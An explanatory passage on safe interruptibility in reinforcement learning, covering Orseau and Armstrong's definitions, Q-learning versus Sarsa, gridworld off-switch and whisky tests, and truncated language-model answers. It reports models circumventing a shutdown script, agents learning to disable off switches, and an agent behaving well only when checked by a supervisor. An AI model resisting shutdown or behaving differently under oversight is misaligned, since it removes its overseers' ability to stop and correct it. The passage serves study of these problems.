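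The experiments that Thorstad reviews are consistent with both views. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. The stakes in these tests were not catastrophic, and Thorstad considers a single task too little evidence to predict what would happen if they were.

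## What it means for a learning agent to be safely interruptible

The agents in the shutdown problem work out in advance what they would lose if someone pressed the button. A robot that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid its operator without this foresight, because every stop during training becomes part of its experience. Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep those stops from distorting what the robot learns to do.

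Orseau and Armstrong defined interruptibility more narrowly than the everyday word suggests. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the term means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems. Orseau and Armstrong assume the button works and ask what the agent learns from its use. Newspapers nevertheless described their work as "Google's big red button", a description that El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) called misleading in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

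### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that can either stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in, for a reward of 1. Carrying earns more because it is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing for the trip.

Ignoring how long each job takes, a trip outside is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6. A robot that learns from its rewards will therefore learn to stay inside.

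Whether the robot has made a mistake depends on whether the interruptions are part of its task. If someone will always have to rescue it from the rain, sorting boxes may be the better use of its time. Orseau and Armstrong stipulate that the interruptions are external to the task. The Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of the paper gives a clearer example. Engineers training a Mars rover on Earth might shut it down and return it to its starting point whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody can do that on Mars, so the rover should not learn to plan for these interruptions.

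An obvious remedy is to delete every interrupted episode from the training data. This would work in the warehouse, because the trips that rain cut short would otherwise have yielded as much reward as the rest. It fails when interruptions coincide with bad luck. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action is worth 0.45 and another only 0.3, because the second sometimes leads to a state with poor prospects. Suppose that an operator always interrupts the agent in that state and the designers delete those episodes. Only the lucky outcomes of the second action remain, so its estimated value doubles to 0.6 and the agent switches to it, even though that action gets it interrupted more often.

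### Changing the policy instead of the task

Armstrong had earlier proposed cancelling the effect of a single interruption with compensatory rewards, the idea behind utility indifference. For repeated interruptions, Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating each one as a temporary change in the agent's policy rather than an event in its environment.

Suppose the robot is outside in the rain and about to pick up a box when it is shut down. An onlooker would see the same thing whether the shutdown counts as an event in the environment or as a change of policy, but the robot would learn different things. If it counts as an event in the environment, the robot has tried to carry a box and received a reward of 0, so it lowers its estimate of the value of carrying. If it counts as a change of policy, a different rule took over and selected a different action, such as stopping. The reward of 0 was for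 that action, and the robot has learned nothing new about carrying boxes, which has given a reward of 1 every time the robot has actually done it.

MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) compares safe interruptibility with utility indifference. Utility indifference concerns interventions that change an agent's goals, whereas safe interruptibility concerns interventions that change its policy but not its goals.

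Orseau and Armstrong say that this idea solves only half of the problem. The robot's record of what each action does is now accurate, but the robot might still learn that whenever it goes outside, it tends to stop and earn nothing. Whether it learns this depends on the learning algorithm. Of two standard algorithms, Q-learning leaves the interrupted behaviour out of its estimates of future rewards, while Sarsa includes it.

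### The interruption scheme

An *interruption scheme* has three parts:

- The *initiation function*, I, takes the history h, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far, and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when a signal arrives from the operator's remote control, or when the robot's sensors show that it is on the verge of a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
- The *interruption policy*, π_INT, determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as stepping back from the cliff or stopping all movement.
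- The *bound*, θ_t, is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how often interruptions take effect at step t. The actual probability of an interruption is θ_t × I(h).

Together they turn any policy π, called the *base policy*, into an interruptible one:

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h).

Here π(a | h) is the probability that policy π takes action a after history h. Suppose the operator has sent the signal, so I = 1, and θ is 0.8. The base policy would carry a box with probability 1, and the interruption policy would stop with probability 1. The robot then stops with probability 0.8 and carries the box with probability 0.2. It draws again at each step, so if the signal stays on, it ignores the signal twice in a row 4% of the time.

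Both θ and I are part of the agent, and they describe how likely the robot is to obey once someone has pressed the button, not how likely anyone is to press it. A θ below 1 therefore means that the button sometimes fails by design.

The robot needs to explore, so θ, the probability that it obeys the button, has to start below 1. If an operator pressed the button every time the robot went outside, and the robot always obeyed, it would never carry a box and could never learn that carrying one gives a reward of 1. But people want a button that works, so θ also has to approach 1 as the robot learns.

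θ, the probability that the robot obeys a press of the button, must not approach 1 too quickly. Suppose the chance of ignoring a press at step t were 1/t². Even if the operator pressed the button at every step, the robot would act freely fewer than two times on average, however long it ran. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, this chance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. If it equals 1 divided by the natural logarithm of t, the robot ignores about 14% of presses after a thousand steps and still ignores 7% after a million. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use the same kind of schedule, acknowledge that it is very slow. They explain that it allows for the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether a faster schedule could keep any guarantee of convergence.

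### Why the most rewarding response is the wrong one

The *optimal policy*, written π* here, earns the most reward when nobody interrupts the agent. The *int-optimal policy* is the base policy that earns the most when interruptions are included. Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 to show how much the two policies can differ.

In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second state, action a also gives 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which gives 0.

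Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Suppose that interruptions take effect in the second state at least half the time. Starting from the first state, the agent earns 1 immediately. At the next step it earns at most 0.5 on average, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Even if it earned 1 at every step after that, this would add only 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, for a total of at most 1.75. Always choosing b is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and the agent never enters the state where interruptions happen.

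| Base policy | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose a | 2 | at most 1.75 | at most 1.5 |
| Stay in the first state with b | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The int-optimal policy is therefore to avoid the second state, since 1.8 is more than 1.75. Even an agent that knows exactly how its world works would choose this policy, so the avoidance isn't a failure of learning. A better learner would find the policy sooner. The last column also shows that the more reliable the button is, the stronger the agent's reason to avoid it.

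The same incentive arises with other kinds of interference. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied any process that can change an action after the policy chooses it and before it is executed, including damage to a robot's motors. They proved that an agent that directly maximises the reward it receives learns the policy that is best given those changes. It may therefore have a reason to hide from its overseer or disable an off switch in advance.

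*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of safe interruptibility. An agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 and loses 1 at each step. On the way it passes through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It can take a detour to step on a button that disables the interruptions, and doing so gives the highest expected reward. The designers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions, so they score it on a separate measure, hidden from the agent, that counts only the reward from uninterrupted episodes. The detour lowers the score on this measure because it adds steps. Leike and colleagues note that their measure only approximates Orseau and Armstrong's definition and can fail if the agent knows beforehand whether it will be interrupted.

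### The formal definition

A safely interruptible agent should end up behaving like π*, even though people keep interrupting it. Because the agent must first learn how its environment works, the definition requires this behavior only in the limit.

Many convergence results in reinforcement learning assume that an agent can recover from any mistake and try everything again. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a definition that also covers worlds with irreversible mistakes, so they built on a standard from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let V_t(π, π′) be the expected discounted reward from step t onwards if policy π has produced the history so far and policy π′ now takes over. A policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a given class of environments if, in each of them and with probability 1,

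V_t(π, π*) − V_t(π, π) → 0 as t → ∞.

It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over all steps up to t goes to 0. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up goes to 0.

The weak version exists because the strong one is hard to satisfy. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, with any computable discounting, no policy that always takes the same action after the same history is strongly optimal in every deterministic, computable environment. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) later found a strongly optimal agent with a bounded planning horizon. It explores at random, and does so more often when it expects to learn more.

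Both terms in the difference start from the same history, so an agent that has entered a trap is compared with the best any agent could do from inside it. As Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge, an agent stuck forever in a terrible state therefore counts as optimal.

To define safe interruptibility, Orseau and Armstrong let one policy produce the history and judge another by how well it carries on. A policy π̂ is an *asymptotically optimal extension* of π if V_t(π, π*) − V_t(π, π̂) → 0, or if the average of this difference goes to 0 in the weak version. A base policy π is then *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a schedule of θ rising to 1 that makes π an asymptotically optimal extension of its own interrupted version:

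V_t(INT_θ(π), π*) − V_t(INT_θ(π), π) → 0.

If people interrupt the agent for a very long time and then disconnect the button, the agent should from then on do almost as well as one that knew the environment perfectly. Designers can adapt the schedule of θ to the kind of interruption they expect, but a suitable schedule must exist for every kind, including interruptions at every step.

Theorem 7 shows that the optimal policy π* is safely interruptible in the strong sense. This follows almost directly from the definition, because when π is π*, the two terms are identical and their difference is always 0. The theorem assumes that the agent already knows the optimal policy for its environment. Designers could apply it by training a robot without interruptions and adding the interruption scheme afterwards. The harder case is a robot that is still learning when people interrupt it.

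Theorem 8 shows that the int-optimal policy is not safely interruptible in general, even in the weak sense. In the two-state example, the agent stays in the first state and nobody ever interrupts it. If someone disconnected the button, the agent could earn 2 per step by always choosing a, but it would still earn 1.8 by following its policy. The gap is 0.2 at every step, so the average gap never shrinks.

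### A promise about the long run

The definition sets no deadline, so a robot could avoid its button for the first million steps and still be safely interruptible. In the weak sense, it could keep occasionally avoiding the button forever.

The definition also doesn't make learning safe. It has to hold for every initiation function, including one that never calls for an interruption. In that case the interrupted policy is π, so a safely interruptible agent must also be asymptotically optimal when left alone. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that this requirement is dangerous in worlds with irreversible mistakes. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. Unless its world offers a way to secure nearly the maximum reward forever, it will with probability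 1 either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation.

When θ is below 1, a robot at the edge of a cliff sometimes ignores the signal to step back, and the definition relies on such lapses to let it explore. Ignoring the signal is harmless in a warehouse where the robot can always return to where it was, but at a cliff it defeats the purpose of the interruption. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, avoid this problem by seeking a weaker guarantee than optimality. Their agent leaves exploration to trusted mentors, and also hands over control whenever the reward it expects falls below a threshold. They prove that it eventually performs about as well as its best mentor.

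Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, so there is nothing the agent ought to learn from being interrupted. In practice, people often stop a machine because it is doing the wrong thing. For example, the owner of the vacuum robot that keeps dumping out its dirt might press the button each time it does. If the robot is safely interruptible, the button will stop it more and more reliably, but in the long run its base policy will still be to dump the dirt. To change that policy, someone would have to correct the reward function, and safe interruptibility does not guarantee that an agent will allow the correction.

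## Which learning algorithms are safely interruptible, and what the property leaves out

Whether a robot learns to avoid its button depends on how it revises its estimates after each step. Orseau and Armstrong compared two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, because their update rules differ in a single term.

### Two ways to revise an estimate

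Both algorithms keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, so that it keeps testing actions it currently rates poorly.

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards a target:

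Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α × target.

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the estimate moves. The targets are:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Sarsa is an *on-policy* algorithm, meaning it estimates the value of the behaviour the agent is following. Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it can learn the value of the best behaviour while the agent does something else. Suppose a robot walks along the edge of a cliff and occasionally takes a random step. Q-learning rates the path as if the robot will never take another random step. Sarsa's estimates include the falls, so it learns to prefer a path farther from the edge. An interruption affects Sarsa's estimates in the same way as a random step.

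### One interrupted step

In the two-state example, with its discount factor of 0.5, interruptions in the second state force the agent to take action b for a reward of 0. Suppose the agent has already learned the correct values for a world without interruptions:

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| First state | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 |
| Second state | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

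The agent takes action a in the first state, receives 1 and arrives in the second state, where an interruption makes it take action b. It then updates its estimate for a in the first state. Q-learning uses the highest entry for the second state, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the estimate stays at 2. Sarsa uses the entry for the forced action, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, Sarsa's estimate drops to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.95.

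If the other entries stay the same, a third interrupted visit in a row lowers Sarsa's estimate to about 1.86. That is less than the 1.9 for b, so the agent now prefers to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. The preference lasts because, with a reliable button, staying there earns more.

When the agent is forced to take action b in the second state, both algorithms update the estimate for b and leave the estimate for a unchanged, because the program records the action the agent carried out. If it recorded the action the agent had chosen, Q-learning would attribute the reward of 0 to a. The target would be 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, the estimate for a would fall from 2 to 1.9, and after enough interruptions Q-learning would also avoid the second state.

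Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing one term. Their version, *Safe-Sarsa*, takes the action in the target from the base policy, even when an interruption makes the agent do something else. In the second state the base policy would nearly always choose action a, so the target is usually 2 again and the interruption does not affect it.

### What the guarantees require

By Theorem 14, Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense if θ, the probability that the agent obeys the button, approaches 1 and these conditions hold:

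- The world has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time.
- Rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets both requirements. Because its sum has no limit, the agent can correct any early mistake, and because the squares have a finite sum, random noise dies away.
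- The base policy gradually stops exploring, yet the interrupted agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

The last condition explains why θ has to rise so slowly. Suppose there are two actions and the operator presses the button at every step. The agent may have to ignore the button and then explore to try a given action, so it tries that action with probability at least (1 − θ) × ε/2. If ε and 1 − θ both equal 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, this lower bound is 1/(2n). Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, the agent tries the action infinitely often with probability 1. If both equalled 1/n, the probabilities would have a finite sum, and the agent might try the action a few times and never again.

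The rest of the proof relies on an older result that Q-learning's table converges to the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, however it chooses its actions. Interruptions affect how often each entry is updated, but not the value it is updated toward. Since the base policy eventually always picks the action with the highest value in the table, it becomes optimal for a world without interruptions.

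Sarsa's table also converges, but to the values of the interrupted policy. Orseau and Armstrong show that, on average, its update shrinks the distance to those values by a factor of at least γ, apart from an error that goes to zero. The two-state example then proves Theorem 15, that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. Safe-Sarsa's target does not depend on θ, so its table converges to the values Sarsa would learn without interruptions. These are the optimal values, which gives Theorem 17.

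### An agent for every computable world

Few real environments are finite and let an agent undo every mistake, so Orseau and Armstrong asked whether an agent that can learn about far more complicated worlds could also be safely interruptible.

Without additional exploration, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, so it would fail the definition of safe interruptibility even if nobody ever interrupted it. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior probability, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and plans for the highest expected reward. This makes it optimal only relative to its prior. If the prior makes a harmless action look disastrous, AIXI may never try it and so never correct the mistake.

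Orseau and Armstrong instead adapted an agent that Lattimore and Hutter had designed to be weakly optimal in every deterministic, computable environment. The agent keeps a list of all such environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. From time to time it starts a burst of random actions, about log t steps long, where t is the current time step. No program could carry out this procedure, so the agent is purely theoretical.

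In the original design, a burst begins at step t with probability 1/t. To leave enough of these bursts undisturbed, the chance of ignoring the button could shrink no faster than 1/log(log t). With natural logarithms, the agent would still ignore 38% of presses after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong made bursts more frequent, with probability shrinking like 1/√t. This lets the chance of ignoring the button shrink faster, like 1/log t, so the agent would ignore only 7% of presses after a million steps. They also had the agent keep the same model between bursts, which simplifies the proof.

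Theorem 18 states that the modified agent is weakly safely interruptible. The agent moves down its list whenever an observation contradicts its current model. It can never move past the true environment, so it eventually settles on one model, which may be wrong. Suppose that, by acting on this model, the agent loses more than some fixed amount at a share of its steps that doesn't shrink to 0. At each of those steps, it could expose the error within a fixed number of steps by following either the best policy for the model or the best policy for the real world. Bursts eventually last longer than that, and θ rises slowly enough that the agent will, by luck, complete infinitely many of these tests without interruption. The agent would then have rejected the model, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on it. The bursts take up a vanishing share of the agent's time, so the average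 loss goes to 0.

Orseau and Armstrong offer this result as a counterexample to the concern, raised by Omohundro and others, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. It shows that the ability to learn about almost any world does not by itself produce resistance. But the result depends on treating the override as part of the agent's policy. The agent plans as though it will carry out every action it chooses, and the world it models does not include the computer it runs on. A real off switch is a physical object, and an agent that understood its own computer could predict what pressing the switch would do.

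### Several learners at once

Separate problems arise when agents learn from one another's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both earn rewards for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the first car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't dare to brake when the second car is right behind him. The second car, whose passenger never interrupts it, therefore learns to tailgate, because it loses less reward by following closely than by slowing down when Adam brakes. Adam can still take over his car, but if there is snow on the road he can no longer slow down safely. This could happen even if each car used an algorithm that is safely interruptible for a single agent.

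The original definition compares an agent with the optimal policy, but when several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by how the agents learn. The agents must keep trying every action in every state. Also, given the current state, action and Q-tables, the probability of each possible update must not depend on θ, which sets how likely interruptions are.

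Q-learning agents meet this definition if they can observe one another's actions, but not if they see only their own. For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. If the second agent already prefers 1, it chooses 0 only when it isn't interrupted and picks 0 while exploring, which has a probability of (1 − θ) × ε/2. With ε = 0.2, this is 10% without interruptions but only 1% when θ is 0.9. Because the first agent can't observe its partner's actions, it learns that choosing 0 rarely earns a reward.

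The remedy is to signal to every agent whether any of them was interrupted during a step, so that they can all leave interrupted steps out of their learning. Deleting interrupted data can distort what an agent learns, as the last section's example of deleted episodes showed, but it is safe here because the interruption depends on the state before the agents act and not on the outcome. The remaining steps are therefore a fair sample of what each action does. If the agents could settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour, interruptions may still affect which one they settle into. El Mhamdi and colleagues also leave open what happens when neural networks replace the tables, since a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into.

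### Tests on small grids

In 2017, Leike and colleagues ran an early comparison of neural-network agents using their interruptibility test, a corridor with a button that disables interruptions. They trained two algorithms for a million steps each: Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, and A2C, an on-policy method. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory for tabular algorithms predicts, but only after Leike and colleagues changed their program so that it learned from the action it carried out instead of the one it had proposed.

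Another of their tests shows the downside of ignoring overrides. An agent walks towards a gold coin worth 50 and can drink a flask of whisky on the way for an extra 5. If it drinks, 90% of its later moves are random and it takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it computes its targets as if it will choose the best action at every later step. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it learned to walk around the flask.

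They also switched off Rainbow's usual multi-step targets, which are calculated from the rewards of several steps in a row. With three-step targets, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because these targets include the effects of actions the agent took. Multi-step targets help in this test, but they would presumably make an agent more sensitive to interruptions. An engineer who turned them on to speed up learning could lose safe interruptibility without noticing.

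Leike and colleagues explained these results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt showed in 2021 that this does not predict how an agent will behave. They tested an on-policy algorithm, Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe-Sarsa, and found that it ignored overrides just as Q-learning did. What matters is whether the algorithm's targets depend on the actions the agent chose or on the actions that replaced them. They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries out variations of a whole policy and keeps those that earn the most. On slightly modified versions of the two grids, the algorithms learned the following:

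| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms behaves well in both tests, because each one either takes overrides into account or ignores them. A designer can get around this by treating some overrides as part of the environment. If the program records the move that the drunken agent intended instead of the random move it made, Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky. But the designer then has to decide in advance which overrides the agent should learn from and which it should ignore.

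Langlois and Everitt's third experiment tests for deception. An agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in both it can earn one extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3 points. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw in both settings and kept getting caught. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned the most points. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that kept getting caught are preferable, because their behaviour shows the overseer that the reward function is wrong.

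These experiments also give some idea of how long agents can take to approach the limit in the theorems. Langlois and Everitt mostly used learning rates that shrink in the way the proofs require. With those rates, agents in the off-switch test took extremely long to learn how bad a permanent interruption is, even though the grid had only a handful of cells. Langlois and Everitt therefore fixed the learning rate at 0.1 for that test. This breaks the condition that the squared learning rates have a finite sum, and individual runs of Virtual Sarsa then switched back and forth between disabling the off switch and leaving it alone.

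### No reason to keep the button working

An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to disable its button, but also no reason to protect it. A Q-learning robot will take the shortest route through the warehouse even if that cuts the button's cable. The corrected agent in the shutdown problem had the same weakness when it built construction machines that nobody could stop.

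Yudkowsky made a broader version of this criticism in *Interruptibility*. He thought the work concerned fairly simple systems that repeat what worked and avoid what did not, and that it changed only what happens after an actual interruption. In his view, it does not protect against an AI that has never been stopped but works out that someone might stop it. He added that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it.

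The first objection holds for Q-learning but does not quite fit the universal agent, which plans ahead. That agent ignores interruptions because of how it plans, whether or not it has experienced one. The second objection applies to both. The definition gives an agent no reason to preserve the algorithm that makes it safely interruptible, and neither proof covers an agent that can rewrite itself. Orseau and Armstrong did not claim otherwise, and assumed that the means of interruption would stay in place.

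Engineers can try to secure that assumption separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges, and to include milder measures such as slowing or pausing the agent. These controls are well suited to an indifferent agent, which might damage them by accident but will not deliberately target them. They offer weaker protection against an agent that has a reason to attack them.

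### Scheduled stops and the return of control

Sometimes an agent should plan for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that is switched off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, and one that gets advance notice of a stop. People would want such a robot to leave its work in good order. But a safely interruptible robot acts as though the stop will not happen, so it may well pick up another heavy box at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions might require a completely different solution.

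Even an unannounced interruption can cause problems after it ends. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda et al., 2026) studies simulated drones that a remote pilot or a collision-avoidance system can temporarily take over. The drone's policy is a neural network with a memory that summarises what the drone has observed. During an override, the memory keeps updating, but on the results of manoeuvres the policy did not choose. When the policy regained control, its memory held less usable information about the task, and the risk of collision was higher.

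Conrad and colleagues then built networks that receive information about the override. The best one had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than an ordinary network with memory, and flew just as well when nobody intervened. So an agent with a memory may need to know that it has been overridden, even if this knowledge should not affect its goals or preferred routes. But the same information could also help a learner predict overrides and avoid them.

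Language-model agents have a similar problem when people interrupt them with new instructions. In this setting, *interruptible* means able to cope with those instructions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web browser tasks during which the user added to, revised or withdrew part of the request. Even without resisting the interruption, the agents often carried on with outdated assumptions or gave answers that did not fit the new request.

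### Language models and cut-off answers

Developers commonly train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which need no table of values. The model produces an answer and receives a reward, and training makes answers that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. Orseau and Armstrong said it was unclear whether all algorithms of this kind could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues class both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as unsafe, but say a simple modification can sometimes fix them. Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, in one experiment. They reported that it behaves differently from all the other algorithms they had analysed, and left a precise description to future work.

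The theorems would be hard to apply to a language model because they assume that the agent returns to every state infinitely often. A language model's state is the whole text so far, and the same long text almost never occurs twice.

Ordinary training of language models includes a close parallel to interruption. Developers set a maximum length for answers and cut off any that exceed it. A truncated answer usually gets no reward, even if its reasoning was sound, because the final result is missing. Developers therefore have to decide whether the model should learn from being cut off, and they have made different choices. *DAPO* (2025) reports that leaving truncated answers out of the updates made training much more stable and improved results. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that it was better to keep counting them as failures, which made answers more concise and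 preserved the model's ability to improve later in training.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, worked out what a model learns when its training ignores the cut-offs completely. They used a method with two networks: an *actor*, which writes the answers, and a *critic*, which predicts the reward so that training can tell whether an answer did better than expected. When they removed truncated answers from the training of both, the average reward of the completed answers rose. But the share of answers cut off approached 100%, and the overall reward stayed low. They proved that, with an accurate critic, this training maximises

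E[reward | the answer is complete]

and so gives the model no direct reason to finish its answers.

Suppose a model gives short and long answers equally often. Short answers are always complete and earn 0.8. Long answers earn 1 if complete, but nine in ten are truncated and earn 0. If the actor and critic both skip truncated answers, the critic predicts a reward of about 0.82, the average for completed answers. Short answers fall slightly below that prediction and completed long ones exceed it, so the model shifts towards long answers, although these earn only 0.1 on average. If the critic also learns from truncated answers, it predicts 0.45. Short answers now exceed the prediction, and because they are complete far more often than long ones, the model shifts towards them. Zhou and colleagues recommend this second arrangement, in which only the actor skips truncated answers. It was the most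 stable of the three they compared, though it did not prevent every collapse in reward.

Developers want a language model to learn to avoid being cut off by length limits, but they do not want it to learn to avoid shutdown. Dropping every interrupted run from the training of both networks would not be enough to make the model safely interruptible. The model would favour whatever does best in the runs that nobody interrupts, even if it leads to more interruptions. Deleted episodes cause the same distortion in simpler agents. A safely interruptible agent should maximise the reward it would earn if nobody interrupted it. This equals the average over uninterrupted runs only if interruptions have nothing to do with how well a run would have gone, but people are more likely to stop an agent when something is going wrong. El Mhamdi and colleagues could avoid the problem by dropping single steps,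 but that does not work when a model receives one reward for a whole answer.

*Corrigibility Transformation* changes the agent's goal instead. The agent predicts the reward it would receive if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up. It then pursues that prediction one step at a time, so preventing the changes gains it nothing. The method is also meant to make an agent accept overrides in the middle of an action. It produced the intended behaviour in small grid worlds and in language models, but the language models received it only through their prompts, so this experiment does not show what training would do.

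A language-model agent may also read in its instructions that a shutdown is coming, without having experienced one in training. Yudkowsky said the 2016 results did not cover this kind of foresight. Evaluations such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) have found that language-model agents sometimes do not comply with shutdown requests.

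## Machines that ignore a fact by design

Designers can't easily hide a shutdown from an agent that reads its own instructions, but they could make sure that knowing about it doesn't affect what the agent does. A machine is *deliberately ignorant* of a fact, in this sense, if changing the fact, or the probability the machine assigns to it, wouldn't change any of its choices. The ignorance may be temporary. For example, the corrected agent in the shutdown problem ignores how likely it is that the button will be pressed, but still shuts down once it is.

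### Three ways to ignore a power cut

Suppose the engineers testing the Mars rover on Earth cut its power on 90% of afternoons, chosen by a random number generator that the rover cannot influence. They want the rover to plan as if its power will never be cut.

A rover's designers could withhold the information by removing every sensor and record that reveals a power cut. The rover might still infer the cut from its clock or battery, or learn to prevent cuts without knowing about them. Riedl and Harrison (2017) point out in *Enter the Matrix* that a robot with no knowledge of its off switch can discover by trial and error that locking a certain door leads to longer runs and more reward.

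The engineers could also give the rover a false belief by setting its probability of a power cut to zero. Bayesian updating multiplies prior probabilities, so no evidence can raise a prior of zero. After a power cut, the rover would have to explain the missing hours some other way, perhaps by concluding that its clock is broken, and its other predictions would become less accurate.

The remaining possibility is a rover that correctly predicts a 90% chance of a power cut but acts as if the chance were zero. The engineers can build it by changing its utilities but not its beliefs.

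### Trading probabilities for utilities

Suppose a long survey is worth 10 if the power stays on and 0 if it fails, while a short survey is worth 6 either way.

| | Long survey | Short survey |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, original utilities | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 |
| False belief that the power will stay on | 10 | 6 |
| Correct beliefs, every power cut worth 5 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1 |

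The rover originally chooses the short survey. It switches to the long one if it has the false belief, or if its beliefs are correct but every outcome with a power cut has the same utility. In the second case, the power cut adds 4.5 to both options, so only the afternoons with power can affect its choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, proved that this works for any constant and any number of steps, as long as the agent cannot influence the event.

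Expected utility depends on probabilities and utilities only through their products, so multiplying all the utilities in one outcome by nine affects an agent's choices in the same way as multiplying the odds of that outcome by nine.

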